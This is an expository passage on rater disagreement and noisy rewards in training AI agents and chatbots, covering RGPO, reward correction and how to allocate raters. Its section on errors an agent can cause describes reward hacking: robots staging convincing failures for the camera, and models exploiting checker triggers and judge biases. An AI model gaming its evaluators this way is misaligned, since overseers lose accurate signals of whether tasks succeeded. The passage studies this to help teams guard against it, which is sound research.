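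RGPO first estimates each rater's error rates with the three-way version of Dawid–Skene, and averages the rater's accuracy on wins, losses and ties into one reliability score. It then picks the likeliest true answer for each pair and discards the pairs it estimates to be ties. For the rest, let $c$ be the share of the votes for one response, counting each vote in proportion to the rater's reliability and leaving out votes for a tie. The pair's weight in training is

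$$w=\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\Bigr),\qquad H=-c\log_2 c-(1-c)\log_2(1-c)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the vote, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. $\lambda$ is normally 1. For a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters, $c$ is 0.6 and $H$ is 0.971, so the weight is 0.51. For a 5–0 vote, $H$ is 0 and the weight is 0.88.

| Vote | Gap with a soft label | Gap with a soft label and Chen's imaginary item | RGPO weight |
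|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 4–1 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| 5–0 | no limit | 2.2 | 0.88 |

The unanimous pair therefore counts only 1.7 times as much as the narrowest split, because the formula gives every pair a weight of at least one half. Differences in rater reliability hardly change this. Most raters in MultiPref, one of the two datasets, had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. If the three raters in the majority scored 0.8 and the two dissenters 0.5, the weight would rise only from 0.51 to 0.56. RGPO also keeps the rounded label, so a 3–2 pair still pushes the scores apart without limit, but more slowly than a unanimous pair.

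MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses with about four votes each, from 227 people. Counting all votes equally produced ties in 12% of the pairs, and RGPO raised that to 29%. In HelpSteer2, the other dataset, ties rose from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues interpret the extra ties as ambiguous pairs for which a simple vote would have picked a winner.

The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, trained with DPO on MultiPref. Each score is the percentage of the model's answers that beat those of an older GPT-4 model on one of two automated benchmarks. Scores on the first benchmark are adjusted for answer length.

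| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO without low-confidence votes | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Consensus weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability, which relabels some pairs and removes others. Consensus weights alone barely changed the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, though they helped a little when combined with the reliability estimates. The best length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, 39.1, came from setting $\lambda$ to 3, which lowers the weight of a 5–0 pair to 0.66 and so makes the weights nearly equal.

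Dropping low-confidence votes is a much simpler alternative, and it achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard but only a fifth on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the filter removed only the 4% of votes that raters had marked as "not confident" or a random guess, while RGPO removed 19% of the pairs that plain DPO trained on. A filter that discarded as much data as RGPO would better test whether reliability estimates add anything. Removing those pairs also accounts for RGPO's speed-up of about 19%, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to cleaner training signals.

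RGPO's gains varied. The largest came with SimPO, a variant of DPO, where another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 73.1% to 80.1% on AlpacaEval 2. But adding RGPO to plain DPO on MultiPref slightly lowered the same model's Arena-Hard score. On HelpSteer2, SimPO training cut Llama-3's raw AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6% to 12.3%, and adding RGPO brought it back up to only 25.6%.

HelpSteer2 does not record who cast each vote, so the team treated each position in the list of votes as if it were a single rater. RGPO still helped there, which suggests that some of its benefit doesn't depend on knowing who the raters are. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and no experiment involved an agent carrying out a task. Using RGPO on agents would require several raters for each pair, which DeepMind's Playhouse data mostly lacks.

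### When is a comparison easier to agree on than a verdict?

The usual argument for preferences is that, as Liu and colleagues note, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This doesn't mean that raters agree more often on comparisons than on verdicts.

A simple model shows when raters would agree more on comparisons than on verdicts. Suppose the quality of attempts is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each rater perceives it with a typical error of 0.1. If two raters both pass attempts above 0.5, they disagree on 11% of verdicts and 14% of comparisons between two random attempts. They disagree more on comparisons because each rater can misjudge two attempts instead of one. If one rater passes attempts above 0.4 and the other passes those above 0.6, they disagree on 21% of verdicts but still on only 14% of comparisons. Raters agree more on comparisons once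 their pass marks differ by more than about 0.1, the size of their typical error.

Comparisons therefore help most when raters differ in strictness, as they do over the agent that drops the tissue roll and recovers. If a team has already agreed on a pass mark, verdicts may be better.

The figures from Wang, Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Three annotators independently labelled 100 recordings of computer-use agents, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 for whether an agent completed the task correctly but 0.72 for which agent was better. The model with a shared pass mark gives 0.77 and 0.71. With only 100 recordings, the close match is partly luck, and the preference form also allowed ties, which gave annotators another way to disagree.

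Comparisons are also hard when the two attempts are about equally good, as in the *R2S-Eval* videos where both robots succeeded or both failed. Two raters may agree that both robots succeeded but disagree about whether the faster or the smoother one was better. Users of Computer Agent Arena cared mainly about correctness, but they also favoured agents that corrected their own mistakes or interacted well with them. Asking raters which attempt was better can therefore bring back the disagreements over process that asking only whether each attempt succeeded avoids.

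When raters can't call a tie, they have to pick a winner even between attempts that seem equally good, and the reward model is then trained on these arbitrary choices as real preferences. Yuan and colleagues' data allow ties, which get a training target of 0.5. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together, whereas a forced choice from a single rater pushes them apart as if one attempt had clearly won.

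## What does disagreement do to an agent trained on the verdicts?

A wrong verdict either rewards the agent for failing or gives it no reward for succeeding. The harm depends partly on how often raters give wrong verdicts, but more on whether the agent can learn to cause them.

Let $a$ be the false-success rate (the share of failed episodes that receive a success verdict) and $b$ the false-failure rate (the share of successful episodes that receive a failure verdict). In the Dawid–Skene notation, a single rater $j$ has $a=1-F_j$ and $b=1-S_j$. If several raters vote, $a$ and $b$ are the error rates of the combined verdict.

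### Errors that are equally common for all behaviour

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share $r$ of its attempts, and every success verdict earns it a reward of 1. It collects the reward on $1-b$ of its successes and on $a$ of its failures, so its expected reward is

$$r(1-b)+(1-r)a = a+(1-a-b)\,r$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all behaviour and $a+b$ is less than 1, the agent that succeeds most often still gets the highest average reward. For example, if a rater is right 88% of the time, so that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.12, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.576, and one that succeeds 45% of the time gets 0.462. The gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.114. If $a+b$ is 1, the verdicts carry no information, and above 1 they reward failure more than success.

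Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a common way of training language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average. The constant $a$ raises every attempt's expected reward equally, so it drops out of the comparison, and the remaining factor, $1-a-b$, sets the speed of learning. When this factor is 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps, but the final result doesn't change.

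That conclusion holds only if the verdicts alone shape the agent. Teams often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, an agent may otherwise exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Noisier verdicts weaken the effect of the reward, so the agent ends up closer to the starting model.

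Penalties have a similar effect. Suppose that working carefully raises a robot's success rate from 45% to 60%, and the team subtracts 0.13 from the reward for the extra time. With true verdicts, careful work raises the average reward by 0.15 before the penalty, so it is worthwhile. With the 88% rater, it adds only 0.114, which is less than the penalty, so the robot learns to hurry.

### The cost in extra attempts

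With noisy verdicts, the agent also needs more attempts to find out what works. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) proves that noise multiplies the number of samples needed for a given guarantee by at most about $1/(1-a-b)^2$. This bound is 1.7 for the 88% rater and 1.2 for a majority vote of three such raters who err independently.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so it doesn't depend on how often the agent succeeds. The next table accounts for the success rate and shows how many attempts each of two agents must make before the gap between their average rewards is twice its standard error. In all three noisy rows, $1-a-b$ is 0.76.

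| Errors in the verdicts | Agents that succeed 5% and 10% of the time | Agents that succeed 90% and 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 220 |
| 24% false failures | 296 | 1,155 |
| 12% of each | 805 | 805 |
| 24% false successes | 1,155 | 296 |

When success is rare, as with the agent in the section on voting that succeeds 5% of the time, nearly every episode is a failure that a rater could pass by mistake. False successes then multiply the number of attempts by five, while false failures add only a third. The reverse is true for agents that nearly always succeed.

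### Correcting the reward

A team that knows $a$ and $b$ can undo their effect on the average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived the correction for classifiers trained on labels that flip at known rates, and Wang, Liu and Li carried it over to rewards. For a verdict $y$ of 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

$$\hat y=\frac{y-a}{1-a-b}$$

With the rater who is 88% accurate, a success verdict gives a reward of 1.16 and a failure verdict gives −0.16. The corrected reward averages exactly 1 over real successes and 0 over real failures. In the example of the hurrying robot, the correction restores the full gain of 0.15, so careful work is again the better choice for the robot.

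When raters judge moments instead of whole episodes, every unproductive moment has a chance $a$ of an undeserved reward, so an agent can earn more by taking longer. The corrected reward for such moments averages zero.

The correction also magnifies random variation because it divides by $1-a-b$, and this variation grows without limit as $a+b$ approaches 1. The correction is only a shift and a rescaling, so standardising rewards within each group of attempts cancels it. If the training algorithm does this, a team must apply the correction after that step.

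Natarajan and colleagues' work implies that a reward model's cutoff for success may need to move. A model trained on uncorrected verdicts predicts $a+(1-a-b)p$, where $p$ is the true probability of success. If $a$ is 0.30 and $b$ is 0.10, an episode with an even chance of being a success scores 0.60, so 0.60 is the right cutoff.

Teams rarely know the error rates. Wang, Liu and Li estimate them by collecting several rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the most common one as true. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a cheaper method for answers to maths problems. A simple program checks every answer, and a language model re-examines those the program rejects, which gives an estimate of $b$. A team with human raters could do the same by having a second person re-rate a sample of the episodes rated as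 failures.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, that this method raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With errors from real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Graded rewards need more care, because errors can change which behaviour earns the most reward even if they depend only on the true grade. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes this point for rewards in general. Suppose that raters award 0, 0.5 or 1, and mistakenly give full marks to 30% of half-finished jobs. An agent that half-finishes every job earns an average of 0.65 instead of the correct 0.5. It therefore scores higher than an agent that completes 60% of its jobs and fails the rest, which earns 0.60.

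### Experiments with random errors

Researchers have tested the theory by training language models with an accurate automatic checker and flipping some of its verdicts at random. The table gives the points lost on 100-point tests scored without errors.

| Source | Errors added | Score without errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | 20% false successes, 10% false failures | 20.8 | 2.2 |
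| Rad and colleagues | 70% false failures | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Rad and colleagues | 70% false successes | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 10% false failures | 48.4 | 0.6 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 10% false successes | 48.4 | 1.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10%, whole groups of attempts flipped | 90.0 | 0.9 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10%, individual attempts flipped | 90.0 | 3.6 |

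Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs. It solved 12.8% of problems before training and 20.8% after training with an error-free checker. The model still improved by 3.2 points when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs, and by 1.8 points when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. With $a$ at 0.6 and $b$ at 0.5, which add up to more than 1, the trained model solved almost no problems, as the formula predicts.

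The larger loss from false successes fits the table of extra attempts, because Rad and colleagues' model mostly failed. The theory also predicts that false failures slow learning when the agent is close to perfect. The experiment couldn't test this, because the model stopped improving or ran out of training far below that level.

Rare success may not be the only reason, though. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports averages over three training runs for a model that got about half of its answers right. At that success rate, the two kinds of error should do about equal harm, but false successes still lowered the score by one point more. With so few runs, that difference may not mean much.

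*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that training was robust when the verdicts on all attempts in a group were flipped together. Late in training, the score was within one point of error-free training at error rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and at 20% the true loss could be almost three points. Flipping a whole group reverses what the agent learns from it, but on average the correct groups outnumber the flipped ones. Flipping verdicts on individual attempts is worse because it corrupts the comparisons within many more groups.

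A rater who misunderstands an instruction would also misjudge a whole group of attempts, but would probably make the same mistake next time. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new random errors each time. When they replaced the checker with a small language model, whose errors weren't random, the best score fell from 90.0 to 70.4.

Other experiments have found both more and less tolerance for wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose maths score rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. Without errors, it reached 75.9%. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

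Some of the tolerance may come from the models' earlier training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, entirely random rewards raised a Qwen model's maths score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so these studies may make training look more robust than it is.

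### Errors that the agent can cause

Everything so far assumes that raters are equally likely to misjudge any failure. Real raters are easier to fool with some failures than with others. Suppose that a household robot can learn one of two ways of working:

| | Plain robot | Convincing robot |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 45% |
| False-success rate $a$ | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| False-failure rate $b$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
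| Expected reward | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.56 | 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.57 |

The convincing robot might finish each attempt with its gripper right beside the object, so that failures look like successes on camera. It succeeds less often than the plain robot but receives more reward, so training reinforces its behavior. More training data makes this worse by making its small advantage in reward easier to detect. Even a robot that never succeeded would receive more reward than the plain one if it fooled raters 57% of the time.

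Reinforcement learning leads an agent to such behaviour without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces a rater's mistake as readily as a real success. When success is rare, exploiting mistakes is often the easier way to earn reward. Suppose that an agent succeeds 5% of the time and its raters are right 88% of the time. Raising its true success rate by ten points adds 0.076 to its expected reward, while raising its false-success rate by the same amount adds 0.095.

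False failures create much less of this pressure. For the same agent, lowering the false-failure rate by ten points adds only 0.005 to the reward. The agent can lower that rate by succeeding in ways that raters recognise more easily, which is usually harmless.

Measuring the raters' errors before training can miss the problem. If one in twenty of the agent's failures is convincing at the start, raters mark about 6% of all its failures as successes. Once the agent has learned to fail only in convincing ways, they mark 30% as successes.

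Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training small language models on sums with a deliberately flawed checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. So did a checker that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the models learned to use other formats. False successes that a model could trigger did more damage:

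- One checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all attempts earned the full reward and the models stopped improving.
- Another accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers that way and mostly still did the sums properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without errors.
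- A third accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The checker that accepts near misses most resembles a lenient human rater, who might accept a can 7 centimetres from the apple when the instruction requires 5. The model learned to come close, and it got no extra reward for doing better.

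According to Egashira and colleagues, the checker's error rate at the start of training does not predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer could cause collapse, while one that accepted them evenly, with a higher error rate, caused only a plateau. The damage depends more on how much a trigger raises the reward and how often the model already uses it. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

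Models don't find every weakness in the judge they are trained on. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases built into an automated judge. The trained models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two.

Errors that depend on what the agent does are also hard to correct afterwards, because the corrected reward uses one pair of error rates for all behaviour. With average rates, the correction would shift and scale both robots' rewards in the same way, and the convincing robot would still get the higher reward. Preference data have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that in some tests, when the errors depended on features of the behaviour, a method designed to resist noisy preferences did badly and a method without special protection often did better.

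### False successes in instruction-following agents

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions or write code. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on faulty checking of longer agent tasks in work published up to September 2026. Some older experiments used simulated agents that follow instructions, but their rewards came from programs or models rather than human raters.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents in three games with rewards from a model that scored how well a recording matched an instruction. The model gave high scores to attempts that did only part of the task or did the steps in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it also earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

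Agents often did worse with these rewards than without them. In the navigation game Minigrid, they scored 24.9 without the rewards and 12.4 or 19.4 with them, depending on the reward model. The team then gave each reward only once, only when the reward model's score was very high, and reduced it if it was too common. These changes raised the two scores to 37.5 and 33.6. In Crafter, a survival game, the same changes lowered the scores slightly.

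The team also compared the two kinds of error by adding them on purpose to a reward built from the game's true state. One version left out some deserved rewards, and the other gave small undeserved rewards at some places on the map. The undeserved rewards did more harm, but the comparison is uneven because a given percentage of the map covers far more places than the same percentage of goals. The team cautions that success was extremely rare in its tasks, which may exaggerate the effect of false successes.

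*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) compared false failures with false successes by randomly flipping the rewards given to a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point. The arm learned even with a very high rate of false failures, but its performance fell sharply as false successes became more common. The errors were random, so the arm could not exploit them. Performance probably fell because an arm is almost never at its target, so even a low rate of false successes produces more undeserved rewards than real ones.

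The team then used a reward with no false successes, which the robot earned only if the camera image exactly matched an image of the goal. Exact matches almost never happen, so the program relabelled some attempts as if the robot's goal had been the result it reached. These robots did about as well as robots trained on the true state of the scene, including at pushing a rope into shape.

Rewarding partly finished instructions can also slow learning. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023) describes simulated reward rules that gave smaller rewards for partial matches. Agents trained with these rewards learned more slowly than agents trained without them, although in theory they could still reach the right behaviour, because complete success earned a larger reward.

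False failures are the main problem in at least one case. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studies instruction-following agents whose reward model learns to tell expert demonstrations from the agent's own attempts. The reward model treats the agent's attempts as failures, including those that succeed, so these errors increase as the agent succeeds more often. They significantly hindered learning. This fits the calculation for agents that nearly always succeed. False successes are therefore the greater danger early in training or on hard tasks, but not always.

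### One rater on many episodes, or several on a few?

A team with a fixed number of verdicts can spread them over many episodes or collect several for each. Comparing two agents is a simple stand-in for training, in which the algorithm repeatedly works out which behaviour earns more reward. The next table gives the attempts and verdicts needed for each agent, by the same standard as before. Each rater is right 88% of the time and errs independently. The majority vote uses a third rater only if the first two disagree. In the last row, a second rater judges only the episodes the first one passed, and an episode counts as a success only if both pass it.

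| | 5% and 10% success: attempts | Verdicts | 45% and 60% success: attempts | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 805 | 805 | 152 | 152 |
| Majority of three | 364 | 805 | 103 | 227 |
| Second rater checks successes | 365 | 430 | 147 | 224 |

If agents succeed about half the time and attempts are cheap, one rater per episode is best. A majority vote needs fewer attempts but about 50% more verdicts, so it is worthwhile only if an attempt costs more than about one and a half verdicts. That is probably true for a physical robot, but not for an agent in a simulator. When success is rare, checking only the successes needs about half as many verdicts as either of the other methods.

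The choice changes if the agent can learn to fool raters, because more episodes can't correct a bias. With one rater per episode, the convincing robot earns 0.57 on average and the plain robot 0.56. The plain robot comes out ahead with either of two other methods. If three raters judge each episode and err independently, their majority gives the convincing robot 0.56 and the plain robot 0.59. Checking successes with a second rater gives them 0.41 and 0.49.

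Using the share of success votes as the reward, a soft label, would not correct the ranking, because the agent would still get partial credit for each rater it fooled. The share has the same average as a single rater's verdict, so the convincing robot would still average 0.57 and the plain robot 0.56.

The advantage disappears if the raters make the same errors. If the second rater passes the same failed episodes as the first, the convincing robot earns 0.53 and the plain robot 0.51, even when every success verdict is checked.

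No published experiment with agents seems to have fixed the total number of verdicts and varied how many each episode received. The nearest results show that a team can train a good agent without several raters per episode. DeepMind trained its Playhouse agent with an average of 1.2 raters per episode. The method of Hosseini and colleagues found the reversed rater with only one rater per pair, whereas they note that the closest earlier methods relied on several people judging the same pair. But a reversed rater stands out by disagreeing with everyone else, and a convincing failure that fools most raters would not.

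The calculation therefore supports using one rater for most episodes, a second rater for successes while they are rare, and several raters for a small random sample. The team should draw a new sample as training goes on, since the agent's behaviour changes. Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own output at the start and end of training. Raters can share errors, so the team should settle the sample's verdicts with better evidence, such as footage from a second camera.

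## What if both readings of the instruction are reasonable?

Suppose a person asks a robot to put a cup "near me", and the robot puts it on a coffee table a metre away. Three of five raters pass the attempt and two fail it, although all five can see the distance. Footage from a second camera wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would show where the cup is but not whether that counts as "near me". The Dawid–Skene model would still estimate the probability that each verdict is the true one, because it assumes that a true verdict exists. The same problem arises when a user asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable.

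### Whose reading counts?

The obvious way to choose between the readings is to go by what the person who gave the instruction wanted. If they asked a robot to put a cup near them and can't reach it from their chair, the robot failed, regardless of what five onlookers think. On this view there is a true verdict, and the onlookers are guessing at it from worse evidence. One objection is that people often have nothing so definite in mind. Someone who says "near me" may not consider any distance until the cup arrives, and may then judge it by how thirsty they are. Defenders can reply that an agent trained on many such judgments still learns what people usually want when they say "near". But if the person had no view, their intention can't determine whether the robot succeeded that time.

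The reasonable-user test that Rosset and colleagues apply to web tasks gives an answer even when both readings are reasonable. It accepts the OpenTable booking because a reasonable user is flexible about the site "unless otherwise stated". Rosset and colleagues also count the outcome as a success if the requested site blocks the agent and it gets a correct result elsewhere. But a user who names Resy has arguably stated otherwise, perhaps because they have credit there. Raters can also substitute their own habits for the reasonable user's. The best defence of the rule is that it is public, so users who know that agents treat the site as flexible can write "only on Resy".

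In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject the search for a single verdict. They argue that outside mathematics, truth is relative and closest to agreement and consensus. Their evidence comes from people who labelled the relation between two terms in medical sentences. Everyone agreed on the label for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Labels were split between "treats" and "prevents" for another sentence, which said that when antibiotics were short, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Aroyo and Welty take this split as a sign that the sentence is vague.

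Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that a single truth makes sense for a question like whether a picture contains a bird, but not where several answers are plausible. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, similarly object to treating human disagreement as technical noise.

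A distribution of verdicts doesn't settle where the robot should put the cup, but it can guide the choice. If three of five raters accept the coffee table and all five accept the chair's armrest, a reward equal to the share of success votes favours the armrest, while majority voting rewards both placements equally. Estimating that share accurately takes many raters. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers stabilised only at about 15 people per sentence. A 3–2 split in favour of success is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of all raters passing the episode.

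Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that whoever has to make a decision needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many. Their program learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. The person running the system then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women. The program draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted labels within each, and takes the median of those averages. In a test on toxic online comments, moderators of online communities chose the makeup of the juries. Across 16 juries, an average of 13.6% of classifications differed from those of a standard classifier. The comments whose classification changed were more contested, with pairs of raters disagreeing on them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

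Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that whoever picks the jurors can exclude a group that matters, and that a company can blame the jury for an unpopular decision. They answer that every dataset already has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label it, and that an explicit jury can be published and challenged. They also insist that the organisation remains responsible for the result.

A jury is better suited to judging toxic comments than most instructions, because a comment affects everyone who reads it, while the result of an instruction usually affects mainly the person who gave it. It therefore makes sense to follow that person's own judgment when it is available and to default to a reasonable user's judgment when it isn't. A jury makes more sense when the result affects several people, such as when a robot tidies a shared kitchen.

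### Telling error from real difference

Whichever of these positions a team takes, it has to remove verdicts that are mistakes. The easiest check is to show raters the same recording again and set aside the verdicts they reverse. According to the review in *Consistency is Key* (2023), researchers who label language data rarely report this check. It can't catch every mistake, because a rater who misunderstood the form will give the same wrong verdict again.

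Asking raters for their reasons is more informative. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs of sentences, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason.

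In one pair, the first sentence said newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said they could cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the second sentence followed from the first, another thought it contradicted the first, and two chose neither. On rereading, the first two annotators rejected their own reasons, leaving "neither" as the only label.

By this test, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. But real differences remained, since the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The researchers had drawn the items from a set already known to divide people, so we can't infer much about ordinary data from the error rate. Seeing other people's reasons may also have persuaded some annotators to give up a defensible view.

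Rosset and colleagues' web raters changed about one in six of their outcome verdicts after seeing an automated verifier's verdicts and reasons, but the number of tasks on which two raters disagreed about the outcome fell only from 21 to 18. The number on which they disagreed about process stayed at 28. Some of the remaining disagreement may be error that the verifier's reasons didn't expose, but its persistence suggests that much of it didn't come from missed evidence.

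The team could also test a more precise wording by replacing "near me" with "where I can reach it without getting up" and having new raters judge the same recordings. If the new raters disagree less, the original wording caused the split. If they don't, the raters may be careless, or the camera may not show how far the person can reach.

However, a smaller split does not show that the new wording is right. Aroyo and Welty found that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force people to make choices they may not believe in. Under one project's rules, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the capital counted as placing her in the capital. Only the person who gave an instruction can say whether such a rule matches what they wanted.

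A team can also check whether raters split by group. Suppose ten wheelchair users and ten other people judge the cup on the coffee table, and all ten of the others pass it but only two of the wheelchair users do. If the verdicts had nothing to do with wheelchair use, twelve passes would split this unevenly in that direction about once in 2,800 cases. A team that tries many groupings will find some uneven splits by chance, so it should confirm the pattern on new episodes.

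*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds this idea into a model related to Dawid–Skene. Each group has its own true label for each item. A rater gives the group's label with a probability that measures the rater's competence, and otherwise answers by habit, regardless of the item. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, NUTMEG recovered both groups' labels, while Dawid–Skene and similar methods got the minority's labels wrong more often as the groups diverged. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumed a single truth.

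NUTMEG would not treat the wheelchair users as careless raters, but it needs each rater's group as an input, and it treats every disagreement within a group as an error. It also needs enough raters per item. If a fifth of the raters belong to the minority and five people judge each item, about a third of the items will have no minority rater.

Demographic forms may not capture the relevant groups. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked raters to reflect on their own standpoint while labelling. This brought out reasons that fixed demographic categories miss, but it also shifted some raters' views and could be emotionally demanding.

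### How much of the disagreement is real?

The best evidence concerns answers from chatbots. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets that RGPO was trained on. Raters had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, and a pair could have more than one:

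| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors here are mistakes by the chatbot, not the raters, that some raters missed or took less seriously. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements reflect things like taste or an unclear request, and that individual preference explains most disagreements better than rater error does.

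This probably understates carelessness. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses rather than asking the raters, so a rater who rejected a long answer by mistake would look like someone who prefers short ones. Three of the researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked their annotators, who then rejected many of their own labels.

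The finding still matters for methods that weight raters by reliability, such as RGPO. If Zhang and colleagues are right, part of the unreliability that RGPO found among MultiPref raters reflects differences in taste, and the method gives less weight to people with unusual tastes. RGPO's better benchmark scores can't show whether they are right, because the automated judges used in the benchmarks have preferences of their own.

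Nobody has done a comparable analysis for agents. In DeepMind's audit of failed attempts in the Playhouse, most rating problems came from strictness or ambiguity rather than plain mistakes. That fits the chatbot result, but the sample is small, and the style of an answer matters much less in tasks like moving a cup.

### Rewards that keep the difference

A reward model can only learn from what it is shown. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the model, such as who the rater is or which question they thought they were answering. Their method gives each option a range of scores instead of one. In one version the range is an average and a spread, as in the model of Fang and colleagues, but without the extra labels that fix the scale. They measure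 the effect of hidden context with

$$r^2=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average scores across options, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the scores for a single option. A low value means hidden context explains much of the variation.

They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The version with an average and a spread had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained only on the helpfulness choices, 0.77 on the harmlessness choices and 0.53 on the mixture, although the data did not indicate that raters had answered two different questions. A team that suspects some of its raters are judging outcome and others process could look for a similar drop.

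The range also allows a cautious reward, which scores an option near the bottom of its range instead of at the average. The researchers tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. The better of two cautious versions did so for 13%. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A cautious reward for the household robot would favour the armrest, which nobody objects to.

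Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognise pairs of responses that raters disagree about. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, and the distributional models they proposed scored between 0.58 and 0.65. The distributional models did better, but not well enough to replace a second rater.

A wide range shows that raters differ but not which raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a way to give each rater a separate reward model. The method learns a few scoring functions that all raters share, and each rater's reward is a weighted mix of them. Adding a rater therefore means estimating only a few weights, which earlier work cited by Freedman did from as few as ten comparisons. A jury of these personal models ranks the possible answers and chooses one by a voting rule that anyone can inspect. With simulated raters,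 changing the jury's make-up or the voting rule could change the result substantially.

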